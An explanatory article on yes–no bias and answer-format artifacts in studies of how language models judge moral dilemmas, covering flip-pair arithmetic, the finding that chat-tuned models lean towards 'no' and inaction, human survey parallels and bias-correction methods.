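# Yes–no response bias and answer-format artifacts in tests of how language models judge moral dilemmas

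## How a moral dilemma becomes a yes or no, and what else the answer records

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People ask them for advice, and companies use them to screen content and grade other models' work, so researchers want to know what moral judgments they give. A common test presents moral dilemmas, which are situations with two defensible courses of action that each sacrifice something morally important. The researcher asks the model to answer with "yes", "no" or the letter of an option, usually many times, and reports the share of each answer as the model's moral preference.

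That share also depends on details with no moral content, such as which option comes first or whether "yes" stands for acting or not acting. When such a detail produces what looks like a moral preference, the result is an answer-format artifact. The best-known example is yes–no bias, a tendency to answer opposite questions, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", with the same word.

### From a dilemma to a single word

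*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gives a typical dilemma, in which a criminal gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model must choose whether to kill him. Killing him is the cost–benefit option, which breaks a moral rule or does harm for a greater total good. Refusing is the rule option, which keeps the rule.

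The researcher then adds a question to the story. In one version, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asks whether the model approves of the cost–benefit course and adds, "Answer ONLY with yes or no." In another, Huang labels the two courses A and B and asks, "Which should you do? Respond solely with A or B." Both are forced-choice formats, which accept only one of the listed answers. In a free-text format, the model states its decision in its own words, and a person or another model later sorts the answer into a verdict.

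Inside the model, the reply starts as a list of probabilities. Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a whole short word and sometimes part of a longer one. For each possible next token the model computes a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The formula contains a number called the temperature, T, which sets how strongly the top-scoring token dominates. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, with scores s(yes) and s(no), then

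P(yes) = e^(s(yes)/T) / (e^(s(yes)/T) + e^(s(no)/T)).

Suppose "yes" scores one point higher than "no". The model then answers "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 99% at 0.2, and 62% at 2. The same scores can look like near-certainty or a mild leaning, so careful studies report the temperature. Most of those discussed here used a temperature of 1.

Fine-tuning is extra training that a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, for instance to make it follow instructions or decline harmful requests. A reasoning setting controls how much reasoning the model may write out before its final answer. A configuration is one model run with one reasoning setting.

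### From many answers to a "preference"

Some researchers use the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers instead of its reply. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, wrote prompts that called for a one-token answer and took the probability of each option at that first token as the strength of the model's preference. This method needs no repeated sampling, but it assumes that the first token reflects the model's judgment, even though the model has not yet generated any reasoning. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits their conclusions.

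Most studies sample replies and count them. Sauter and Schirmer used three wordings of the question and two orders of the options, and repeated each combination ten times, for 60 answers per dilemma. They defined a model's preference on a dilemma as the share of those 60 answers in which it chose the rule-breaking action. By this measure, 19 of their 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule.

Researchers also have to turn each reply into a letter or a word. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses a fairly typical procedure. A program searches the reply for the first "Option A" or "Option B", a second model classifies whatever the search misses, and the researchers drop replies that remain unclear, which were under 2% of the total. Plain yes/no questions are even easier to process. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) processed 152,788 yes/no replies to questions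 about legal texts, and 99.4% of them contained only the one-word answer. So it is usually clear which answer a model gave, but harder to determine what produced it.

Sauter and Schirmer averaged over both option orders, which is called counterbalancing. This keeps an option from benefiting from its position, but the average no longer shows how much the order changed the answers. Wasson and colleagues first analyzed the orders separately. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for many pairs, and derived a ranking of moral principles from the choices. Reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set of answers from the model Grok, the reversal moved the violation of one principle from worst of seven to second-least bad. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the sets of answers,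 four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking, and the four rankings were much alike. For three of those models, however, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

### Asking the question both ways

The remedy is to keep the two versions separate and compare them. Huang's basic unit is the flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision and differ in one morally irrelevant feature. For yes–no bias that feature is polarity, so the two prompts are identical except that the first asks if the model approves and the second asks if it opposes. If a model approves of killing the gang leader, it should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

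Let p+ be the rate at which the model chooses the cost–benefit option when "yes" carries it, and p− the rate when "no" carries it. Two quantities follow:

z = p+ + p− − 1 

b = p+ − p−

Here z is the model's stance, or how far it favours one option over the other once the effect of the format is removed. It runs from −1 (always the rule option) to +1 (always the cost–benefit option). The bias, b, is the model's tendency to favour one answer word regardless of which option that word selects. It is positive for a lean towards "yes" and negative for a lean towards "no".

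Suppose a model answers "yes" 30% of the time to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". A researcher who asks only the first question records 30% support for the cost–benefit option, while one who asks only the second finds 30% opposition and records 70% support. Both results are products of the wording. Taken together, p+ = 0.3 and p− = 0.7 give z = 0 and b = −0.4, so the model leans towards neither course but has a sizeable bias towards answering "no".

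| Pattern of answers | "Yes" to approve | "Yes" to oppose | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady support for the cost–benefit option | 90% | 10% | +0.8 | 0 |
| Support, with a pull towards "no" | 60% | 10% | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| The example above | 30% | 30% | 0 | −0.4 |
| "No" to everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | −1 |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A single question cannot separate stance (z) from bias (b). On the same −1 to +1 scale, the approve question gives 2p+ − 1, which equals z + b, and the oppose question gives 2p− − 1, which equals z − b. The last three rows of the table show that a model can have a stance of zero because it ignores the question entirely, so z should be reported with b.

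The arithmetic assumes, as Huang states, that approving and opposing are complements. But a person with no view might sincerely say both "no, I don't approve" and "no, I don't oppose". Forced yes/no answers cannot fully distinguish this neutrality from inconsistency.

A bias towards "no" can also have more than one source. In a prompt that ends "yes or no", the word "yes" is both the affirmative answer and the option printed first. A model may answer "yes" less often because of the word itself (a word effect) or its place in the list (a position effect), and Huang's design separates the two effects by also printing "no" before "yes". Huang built the design to explain a 2025 finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that chatbots often answer both members of such a pair with the same word.

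### The same effects in people

Survey researchers met these problems decades earlier. People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, a habit called acquiescence. The psychologist Jon Krosnick reviewed the evidence in 1999. Across ten studies, 52% of people on average agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite, which gives a flip-pair b of +0.10, towards agreement. In seven studies that recorded how individuals answered both versions, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Subtracting the second share from the first also gives b, here +0.12. Krosnick put the typical effect at about 10%.

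The size of acquiescence bias depends on who is answering. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, ran the same true/false questions about American elections on two online panels in August 2025. Acquiescence averaged about 12 percentage points on the lower-quality panel and 5 on the better one. Careless and fraudulent respondents seem to account for much of the difference.

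Order effects are usually smaller in people. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. In each, interviewers read two answer options in one order to half the respondents and in reverse to the rest. An option gained 2.19 percentage points on average from coming last. This gain was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, while 1.8% showed a significant effect in the other direction. Pew Research Center (2019) found an average order effect of 3 points across 21 surveys for questions that let people tick several answers, though it also describes a case of 15 points.

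The direction of the order effect depends on whether people read the options or hear them. People tend to favor early options when reading and late ones when listening. Krosnick explains this by arguing that people often settle for an acceptable answer. Readers stop at the first acceptable option, while listeners remember the last one best. Acquiescence fits the same account, because people look first for reasons to agree and may tire before they reach the reasons to disagree. Pollsters shuffle or reverse the list for different respondents. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that this spreads the effect evenly across the options but does not remove it.

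The human figures are useful mainly for comparison, not for predicting how a language model will behave, because a model does not get tired and has no interviewer to please. In people, the effects are roughly 5 to 15 points for agreement and 2 or 3 for order, and occasionally larger.

### GPT-3.5 and the reversed list

An early experiment on a model found an effect far larger than that yardstick. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave a set of well-known psychology surveys to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about a thousand times each. One survey asked for the respondent's political orientation, with options from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The model chose "strongly conservative", the last option, in 99.6% of 1,030 runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the list, it chose "strongly liberal", which was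 now last, in 99.3% of runs.

The survey then asked how much considerations such as harm, fairness and authority matter to right and wrong. The "liberal" runs answered somewhat more like human liberals than the "conservative" runs did, but their answers were still closer to those of human conservatives. A run's political label was therefore a very weak predictor of the moral answers that followed.

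Reversing the order of the answers to a moral vignette in the same study had a less uniform effect. In the vignette, a company chairman makes a decision with a side effect that is harmful in one version and helpful in the other. Respondents rate how much blame or praise the chairman deserves on a seven-point scale. With the original order, GPT-3.5 gave the chairman "a lot of praise" for the helpful side effect in 99.2% of runs and "a lot of blame" for the harmful one in 100%. With the order reversed, it gave "no praise" for the helpful side effect in 96.3% of runs but still gave "a lot of blame" for the harmful one in 94%.

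The flip-pair formulas also work here, with list position as the feature that changes. Let p+ be the rate of choosing the top rating when it is printed last, and p− the rate when it is printed first. For praise, z is about +0.03 and b about +0.96, so the original answer came almost entirely from the position. For blame, z is +0.94 and b is +0.06, so the model did have a stable response to the harmful case. Nobody could have told from the first round of answers which judgment was real, because both were almost unanimous. Hundreds of repeats didn't help, since repetition averages out random variation but not a consistent position bias.

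GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and these effect sizes are no guide to current models. Even in GPT-3.5, the problem didn't affect every answer. Park and colleagues retested nine near-unanimous answers in reverse order, and six persisted.

### Why no answer key exposes the error

In a factual test, a bias towards one word shows up as mistakes. Braun's legal questions had correct answers, so Braun could sort the extra "no" replies that a yes/no wording produced into right and wrong ones. For the model Mistral-Small-24B, the yes/no wording produced 181% more correct "no" answers and 49% more incorrect ones than a neutral two-option wording. For Google's Gemma, the increases were 117% and 330%. The bias can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the errors the model made before, but researchers can measure the effect with an answer key.

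A dilemma has no such key. Thoughtful people disagree about the gang leader, so a "no" that came from the wording looks the same as a "no" that came from a moral view. Human majorities are a poor substitute for a key, and Huang reports human choice rates only as context. Asking a second model to mark the answers assumes that the second model already has the ability being tested. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares this to having students mark each other's homework.

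Without an answer key, a researcher can still check whether a model's answer stays the same when nothing morally relevant has changed. *A Scalable Approach* bases its whole test on this idea, and the flip pair is a small example of it. The check can show that an apparent preference is an artifact. But a model that picked the rule option every time, for whatever reason, would pass, so passing doesn't show that a stable preference is a good one or that moral considerations produced it.

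## The 2025 finding that chatbots lean towards "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave chatbots and people the same dilemmas and found that the chatbots often changed their decision when only the wording changed. They described two biases: omission bias, a preference for not acting when the outcomes are otherwise comparable, which people also have, and yes–no bias, which in most of the chatbots was a lean towards "no". When a question asks "do you do this?", both biases favour "no", so telling them apart takes several versions of a dilemma.

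### Thirteen dilemmas and a preference for doing nothing

Study 1 compared four models with 285 people from a representative US sample. The models were GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 from Anthropic and the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1, as Dolan reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025). Their developers have since replaced all four.

People and models responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems. The moral dilemmas, on topics such as assisted suicide, offered a choice between a cost–benefit option and a rule-based one. In the collective action problems, self-interest competed with the good of the group, as when someone decides whether to save water during a drought. In some prompts the model advised a person, and in others it answered as if it were a participant.

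On the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people. On the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. Dolan adds that this held whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule. This matters because in most well-known dilemmas, following the rule also means doing nothing, so a model that refuses to kill the gang leader in the earlier example may be applying the rule against killing or may simply favor inaction.

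Researchers can separate those two explanations by reversing the default, so that the harm will happen unless somebody intervenes, and following the rule requires action. Huang, who later reused these materials, lists reversed versions for six of the thirteen dilemmas, including those about assisted suicide and a ransom. But reversing the default doesn't rule out a bias towards the word "no". If every question asks whether to act, "no" always means inaction, so a model that answered "no" to everything would look extremely passive.

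### One dilemma in four versions

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the research with a simple case that can be put as four different questions. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. In one version, the question is whether you leave the meeting to help. In another, it is whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. In a third, the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so the action is now going to the meeting.

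| Where you are | Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the meeting to help? | Help, by acting | Meeting, by not acting |
| On the call | Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | Meeting, by not acting | Help, by acting |
| With your roommate | Do you go to the meeting? | Meeting, by acting | Help, by not acting |
| With your roommate | Do you stay with her rather than go? | Help, by not acting | Meeting, by acting |

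Each possible cause of the answers leaves its own pattern across the four questions:

| If the model only... | Leave the call? | Stay on the call? | Go to the meeting? | Stay with her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefers helping | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| prefers the meeting | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| avoids acting | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| favours the word "no" | No | No | No | No |

A researcher who asks only "do you leave the meeting to help?" and gets a "no" can't tell which of the last three rows applies. Adding "do you stay on the call?" exposes a bias towards "no", because a model with that bias contradicts itself by answering "no" to both questions. But a model that avoids acting still gives the same answers as one that values meetings. Switching the default, so that staying requires action, distinguishes those two.

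Real answers mix these tendencies, and the stance z and bias b from the previous section extend to the mixture. Let z(call) be the model's stance towards helping when you are on the call, and z(room) its stance when you are with your roommate, each averaged over the two wordings. Then

preference for helping = (z(room) + z(call)) / 2

omission bias = (z(room) − z(call)) / 2

and b, computed within each situation and averaged, is still the pull towards "yes" or "no".

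If a model answers "yes" 20% of the time when "yes" means acting and 60% of the time when "yes" means not acting, then z(call) = −0.4 and z(room) = +0.4. The model has no preference between helping and the meeting, an omission bias of +0.4, and a yes–no bias b of −0.2. But a researcher who asked only "do you leave the meeting?" would report that it favours the meeting 80% of the time, while one who asked only "do you go to the meeting?" would report the same figure for helping.

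The same arithmetic helps explain the models' answers to questions about helping others. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but an average of 99.25% of the time when it didn't. If "yes" stood for acting and for not acting equally often, these figures give the models a preference for altruism of about +0.5 and an omission bias of about +0.5, compared with roughly zero on both for people. The models leaned towards altruism, but an equally strong reluctance to act cancelled this out when altruism required action. If the questions mostly asked whether to act, though, some of that reluctance could be a tendency to answer "no".

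### Rewording the dilemmas

In Study 2, which had 474 new participants and a preregistered analysis plan, Cheung and colleagues tested the effect of the answer word directly by rewriting the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The omission bias from Study 1 appeared again. Most of the models, but not the human participants, also leaned towards "no", so their decisions changed with the phrasing even when the physical action stayed the same.

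Most of the reworded questions swap one course of action for the other, as in the roommate example, but the endowment dilemma uses "approve" and "oppose". When the actions are swapped, a double "no" is harder to explain as neutrality, because someone on a call will either leave it or stay, unless they find a compromise such as stepping out for a minute.

A test that keeps only half of the versions can easily lose this separation. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for omission bias with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend is waiting for your instruction to put it out of its misery, and the model says whether you should tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the model says whether you should stop them. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias, because both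 answers let events run their course and they lead to opposite outcomes for the deer.

But not acting is "no" in both versions ("do you leave the meeting?" and "do you go to the meeting?" in the roommate dilemma), so a model that favours the word "no" gets the same score as one that avoids acting. In the formulas above, the share of double "no" answers minus the share of double "yes" answers equals the omission bias minus b. Since b is negative for a pull towards "no", the two biases add up. The small chat version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), answered "no" twice in 49.1% of cases and "yes" twice in 5.0%, a score of +0.44 that could come from either bias or both. A low score is also ambiguous, because a pull towards "yes" could hide a real reluctance to act. It would help to also ask "do you let your friend go ahead?", because there "yes" means doing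 nothing.

### How large the lean is, and which models have it

For Study 3, Cheung and colleagues switched to everyday problems, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They recruited 491 participants. Both biases appeared again in the models. 404 Media reports that the yes–no bias on these dilemmas averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. The models' bias was therefore about two to seven times as large as people's.

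The low end of that range is similar in size to acquiescence in surveys, although survey respondents lean towards agreeing. The high end is far larger. With a bias of 33.7 points, a model with no real preference would seem to favour one course by about 67 to 33, and the opposite wording would reverse the result. A user who asks "should I leave?" would tend to get different advice from one who asks "should I stay?", and neither would have reason to suspect it. Maier told Dolan that the team had not studied how much such advice sways people.

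Huang calculates from Cheung and colleagues' data that wording also affected people, whose choices moved by about 12 percentage points on average between framings of the original dilemmas, though not towards "no". Each person answered once, so the human figures compare groups, and opposite tendencies within a group can cancel out, as they partly did in the surveys Krosnick reviewed. Part of the difference between people and models may therefore come from comparing groups of people with individual models.

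The models also differed from one another. An earlier preprint of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, contained only the first two studies, with 490 participants in Study 2. According to its abstract, the models tended to answer "no", except for GPT-4o. In the published abstract, Cheung and colleagues write "most LLMs" and name no exception, and in their significance statement they write "LLMs tend to answer 'no'". The two versions are compatible, because GPT-4o may have shown the bias on the Reddit dilemmas but not on those in Study 2. On the Reddit dilemmas, even the least affected of the four models had a gap of 9.8 points. Still, a reader who sees only the significance statement would think the bias was a general property of chatbots, although the preprint had reported that GPT-4o, a widely used model, did not show it.

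### Did chat tuning cause it?

Cheung told 404 Media that the yes–no bias was surprising because people don't show it, which raises the question of where it came from. Study 4 looked for the answer in the models' training. It compared three models that share a starting point:

- The base version of Llama 3.1 had learned to predict text and had no further training.
- The chat version had gone through fine-tuning to make it a useful and well-behaved assistant.
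- Centaur started from Llama 3.1 and then trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases and the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications", and elsewhere they call this "some evidence". Maier was firmer, telling Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour had caused the biases.

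The comparison supports part of this. The base and chat versions learned from the same text, so a difference between them should come from what happened afterwards. Centaur also had further training but doesn't show the biases, so not all further training produces them. One plausible cause is that companies commonly tune chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who sees one answer at a time may find a cautious "no" sensible, and can't notice that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question. Maier similarly argues that such ratings can't detect these biases and that developers should test for inconsistency directly.

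However, chat tuning trains a model to follow instructions, imitate good answers, earn high ratings and decline harmful requests. Comparing models before and after tuning can't show which of these causes the lean towards "no", so the role of ratings remains a hypothesis. Training on ethics alone also wouldn't easily explain why Braun's models gave extra "no" answers to questions about legal texts.

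The base model's lack of bias is also hard to interpret. A base model continues text and may not treat a dilemma as a question to answer. If it answered more or less at random, it would show neither bias, like the coin-flipping model in the previous section. The result would be much more informative if the base model also had clear stances that differed between dilemmas and held up under rewording. Centaur's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Centaur was trained to reproduce human choices, and people don't lean towards "no", so successful imitation would remove the lean whatever had caused it in other models.

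Evidence from other models suggests that chat tuning alone is not enough to produce the bias. The preprint made an exception for GPT-4o, which was a chat model. In tests from July 2026, Huang found a substantial yes–no bias only in Anthropic's Claude models, whose average b ranged from −0.32 to −0.86 when they answered without extended reasoning. For the chatbots GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models, b was within 0.04 of zero. Those models reason before answering by default, which might explain some of the gap, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a b of −0.21 with extended reasoning.

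Models from a single family can differ just as widely. Lee and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered "no" twice in 11.0% of cases, compared with 49.1% for the 8-billion version. Their measure mixes the two biases, but the comparison is still relevant because the fine-tuning account is supposed to explain both. The larger Gemma and Qwen models also answered "no" twice less often than the smaller ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" twice more often than "no" twice, in 22.7% of cases compared with 6.3%.

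Some part of chat tuning probably introduced or strengthened both biases in Llama 3.1, and whether it does so in other models probably depends on the model and how its developer trained it. To learn more, researchers would need to test base and chat versions from several model families, ideally with snapshots from between tuning stages, and report stance along with bias for each.

### What "no" could stand for

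Rewording the question shows that a model leans towards "no", but doesn't explain why. In every version of the roommate dilemma, answering "no" rejects whatever the question proposes. The lean could therefore be a tendency to reject proposals, rather than a preference for the word "no" or for the option printed last.

These explanations have different consequences. A model inclined to turn down proposals might discourage whatever a user is considering, even when nobody asks for a yes or a no. A bias towards a particular word or position in a list would matter mainly to people who use that format, including most researchers who test models this way. Whether a "no" rejects anything also depends on the question. 404 Media describes the Reddit pairs as asking whether the writer is in the wrong for doing something and whether the writer is in the wrong for not doing it. A "no" to either question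 clears the writer of blame, so a model that answers "no" to both is reassuring the writer.

The explanations also predict different results when the format changes. If the model favors the option listed last, an instruction to answer "no or yes" should reverse the lean. If it favors the word "no", the lean should disappear when the letters A and B replace "yes" and "no". A lean that persists through both changes would point to a real tendency to reject.

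## Whether the pull towards "no" has anything to do with morality

A chatbot that refuses to kill the gang leader may be showing moral caution. But if it also says "no" too often to questions about contract clauses or news headlines, its refusal is weak evidence of caution, because it might have said "no" anyway. Questions without moral content are therefore a useful but limited check, since a model could have both a habit of saying "no" and real moral caution.

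### Legal texts in five wordings

Braun put 7,595 questions about legal texts to five models: Llama in two sizes, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o. Seven of the nine tasks were in English, one was in German and one in Polish. Some were hardly legal at all, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. Each question came in five wordings. For a clause that might be valid or void, they would be:

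- What kind of clause is this? Answer "Valid" or "Void".
- Is this clause valid?
- Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

The neutral wording names two options, A and B, and the others call for "yes" or "no". In English, switching from the named options to a plain yes/no question, in which "yes" stands for A, raised the number of answers equivalent to B in all five models, by between 31% and 203%. If the models acquiesced as people do, they would have chosen A more often instead. Under the "disagree" wording, "no" stands for A, yet four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen B under the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", regardless of which option it stands for.

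The figures for Mistral, which answered 3,394 English questions in each wording, make that conclusion look less secure:

| Wording | Answers for A | Answers for B |
|---|---|---|
| Two named options | 2,704 | 690 |
| Plain yes/no | 1,306 ("yes") | 2,088 ("no") |
| Do you agree? | 1,416 ("yes") | 1,978 ("no") |
| Do you disagree? | 734 ("no") | 2,660 ("yes") |
| Correct answers | 1,679 | 1,715 |

The 203% is Mistral's rise from 690 B answers under the neutral wording to 2,088 equivalent "no" answers to the plain yes/no questions. But B was correct 1,715 times, so Mistral had chosen it far too rarely under the neutral wording. Braun always named option A first, which may have drawn the model towards it, and part of the rise could come from removing that pull. Mistral gave 373 more "no" answers to the yes/no questions than was correct. GPT-4o and the larger Llama also gave too many, while Gemma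 and the smaller Llama gave too few.

Braun reports a 6% rise in "no" for the "disagree" wording, from 690 to 734, but the 690 answers chose B and the 734 chose A. Mistral answered "yes" to this wording 78% of the time. If "agree" and "disagree" are treated as a flip pair, Mistral chose A at a rate of 0.42 when "yes" meant A and 0.22 when "no" did, so b is +0.20, a pull towards "yes". The same calculation gives between +0.26 and +0.30 for Gemma and the two Llamas, and −0.02 for GPT-4o. None of the five models shows a noticeable pull towards "no" on this pair, the only one that reverses what "yes" means.

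Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The plain yes/no wording changed the number of B answers by between −24% and +220% in German and between −29% and +536% in Polish. Braun tested only one task in each language, so the results can't separate the effect of the language from that of the task.

The "don't you agree" wording is hard to interpret in any language, because "yes" can confirm either the statement or its negation. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) compared the first word of a model's reply with the sentence that followed. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions about moral stories, but in 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

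### Headlines and trivia

A better-controlled comparison comes from Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*. They had five models play the part of survey respondents and judge the tone of 213 news headlines. The share of positive judgments depended heavily on the answer format:

| Format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 39.9% |
| Letters K and L, with their meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
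| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

The two yes/no questions form a flip pair with a b of −0.36, so the models had a strong pull towards "no" on a task where moral caution is irrelevant. Almost all of this pull came from the question about negativity, since the question about positivity gave nearly the same result as the letter format. The letter format also produced fewer positive judgments than the scale, which suggests a separate tendency to give negative verdicts in two-way choices, even when the model doesn't have to write "no".

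Lu and colleagues gave the same models 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". Support was 74.5% when the models answered on a scale from 0 to 10, but 60.7% when they answered yes or no. When the digits 1 and 0 replaced the words, support was 65.7% if 1 meant support and 58.7% if 0 did. Much of the extra opposition on these more morally loaded questions therefore seems to come from having only two options. The word "no" may have added to it, but Lu and colleagues didn't test a version in which "no" meant support.

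Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) suggest in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* that models say "no" to factual questions as a shortcut when they lack the knowledge to answer. They first tested what each of four models knew, then asked the same questions both as yes/no questions and as a choice between two fuller answers. The yes/no format increased the lean towards "no" most where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. In those cases, it increased the lean in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Offering "I don't know" as an answer generally weakened the effect, while asking the model to reason step by step usually strengthened it.

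A dilemma has no fact to look up, so a model might also fall back on "no" here because it is uncertain. This is speculation. If it were true, the lean towards "no" should be strongest on contested moral cases, but Huang and colleagues found it stronger on stories about acceptable behaviour than on contested ones.

### Agreeing with "..., right?"

Some models have the opposite habit. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models everyday choices, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. The models could answer only "yes" or "no" to a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") or one with a tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The tag effect is the change in the share of "yes" answers when the tag is added. Parikh tested both options of every choice, so a preference for one name cancels out. A constant habit of saying "yes" also cancels out, because it raises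 the share of "yes" answers equally with and without the tag.

Older models tended to agree slightly more when the tag was present, while newer ones tended to agree less. The effect went from +4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. It fell from zero or above to below zero in five of the six model families, all except DeepSeek's. Within families, the correlation between release order and tag effect averaged −0.50.

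Parikh then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, swapping their meanings across trials. Much of the older models' agreement disappeared. The effect fell from +32 to +4 in MythoMax, from +24 to +6 in Phi-4 and from +16 to zero in Qwen 2.5 72B. The tag had mostly made these models more likely to produce the word "yes", rather than to defer to the user. The newer models' resistance did not depend on the word in this way, since 48 of the 49 models with a clearly negative effect still had a negative effect with letters.

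When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average, so the newer models don't simply contradict people. The trend also depends on which neutral question is the baseline. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?", the tag lowered agreement by 17 points on average, and release order no longer predicted the effect.

Parikh's replies also show that "no" can be a way of declining to answer. In a sample of longer replies, 47 opened with "no", and a human coder judged 24 of those to be refusals or versions of "it depends". A model that must answer a dilemma with one word could use "no" in the same way, and the researcher would record it as a moral verdict.

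### Subtracting the bias from the probabilities

If a model favours one word, an obvious remedy is to subtract the excess before it answers. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, do this in four steps:

1. Take about 100 questions with known answers, half of them "yes" and half "no".
2. For each question, record the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each word.
3. Average these scores separately for "yes" and "no". On a balanced set, an unbiased model should have equal averages, so any difference counts as bias.
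4. On each new question, subtract each word's average from its score and choose the word with the higher result.

The corrected score of word w on question q is

log P(w | q) − m(w),

where m(w) is the word's average from step 3. Suppose the averages are −1.6 for "yes" and −0.4 for "no", and a new question gives −1.0 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". Uncorrected, the model answers "no". The corrected scores are +0.6 and −0.1, so the answer becomes "yes". "No" was still the likelier word, but this question had raised "yes" well above its usual level.

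Bhatt and Ivanova tested the method on 12 open-weight models. On yes/no questions about arithmetic, short stories and everyday knowledge, the models leaned moderately towards "no". The correction made their answers more balanced and generally raised accuracy or left it about the same. On the short stories, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 59.0% to 87.9%, while the chat version, which started at 86.6%, gained only 2.1 points. The base version's answers were more lopsided than the chat version's on all four yes/no datasets, which is some evidence against the idea that chat tuning creates the lean.

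A correction fitted in one setting rarely worked in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, along with 10% between prompt formats and 10% between models in the same family. The prompt formats differed only in what came before the question, which could be an instruction alone or an instruction with two worked examples. Even a small change to the prompt can make the average m(w) wrong, because it reflects everything in the prompt that makes "yes" or "no" a likely next word.

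The first step is a problem for dilemmas because nobody can assemble a set in which "yes" is the right answer to exactly half. The averages could be taken from arithmetic questions, but transferring them between datasets usually fails. Another method, batch calibration, needs no answer key because it subtracts the average over the test questions. On dilemmas, however, it would treat any overall leaning as bias. If a model rejected the cost–benefit option in 18 of 20 dilemmas, the method would lower the score for "no" and push the answers towards an even split, even if the rejections reflected the model's moral judgement.

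Flip pairs can avoid this problem, because consistent answers to a pair always contain one "yes" and one "no", which balances the set. But a researcher who has both answers can already calculate the stance z without token probabilities, which closed models may not provide. A single average per word also can't correct a pull that varies between dilemmas.

### Models that lean in opposite directions

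The direction of the pull can vary between models even when they all get the same questions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short logic questions, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They also asked negated versions, which reverse the correct answer. Their bias score is accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus accuracy on questions where "no" is correct, which is equivalent to b.

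Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no", with scores from +0.84 to −0.66. Models from one developer could differ almost as much. In the Qwen 3 family, the smallest model scored +0.84, the 4-billion-parameter model −0.57, the 8-billion one +0.28 and the 14-billion one −0.39. Anthropic's models also leaned both ways, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25.

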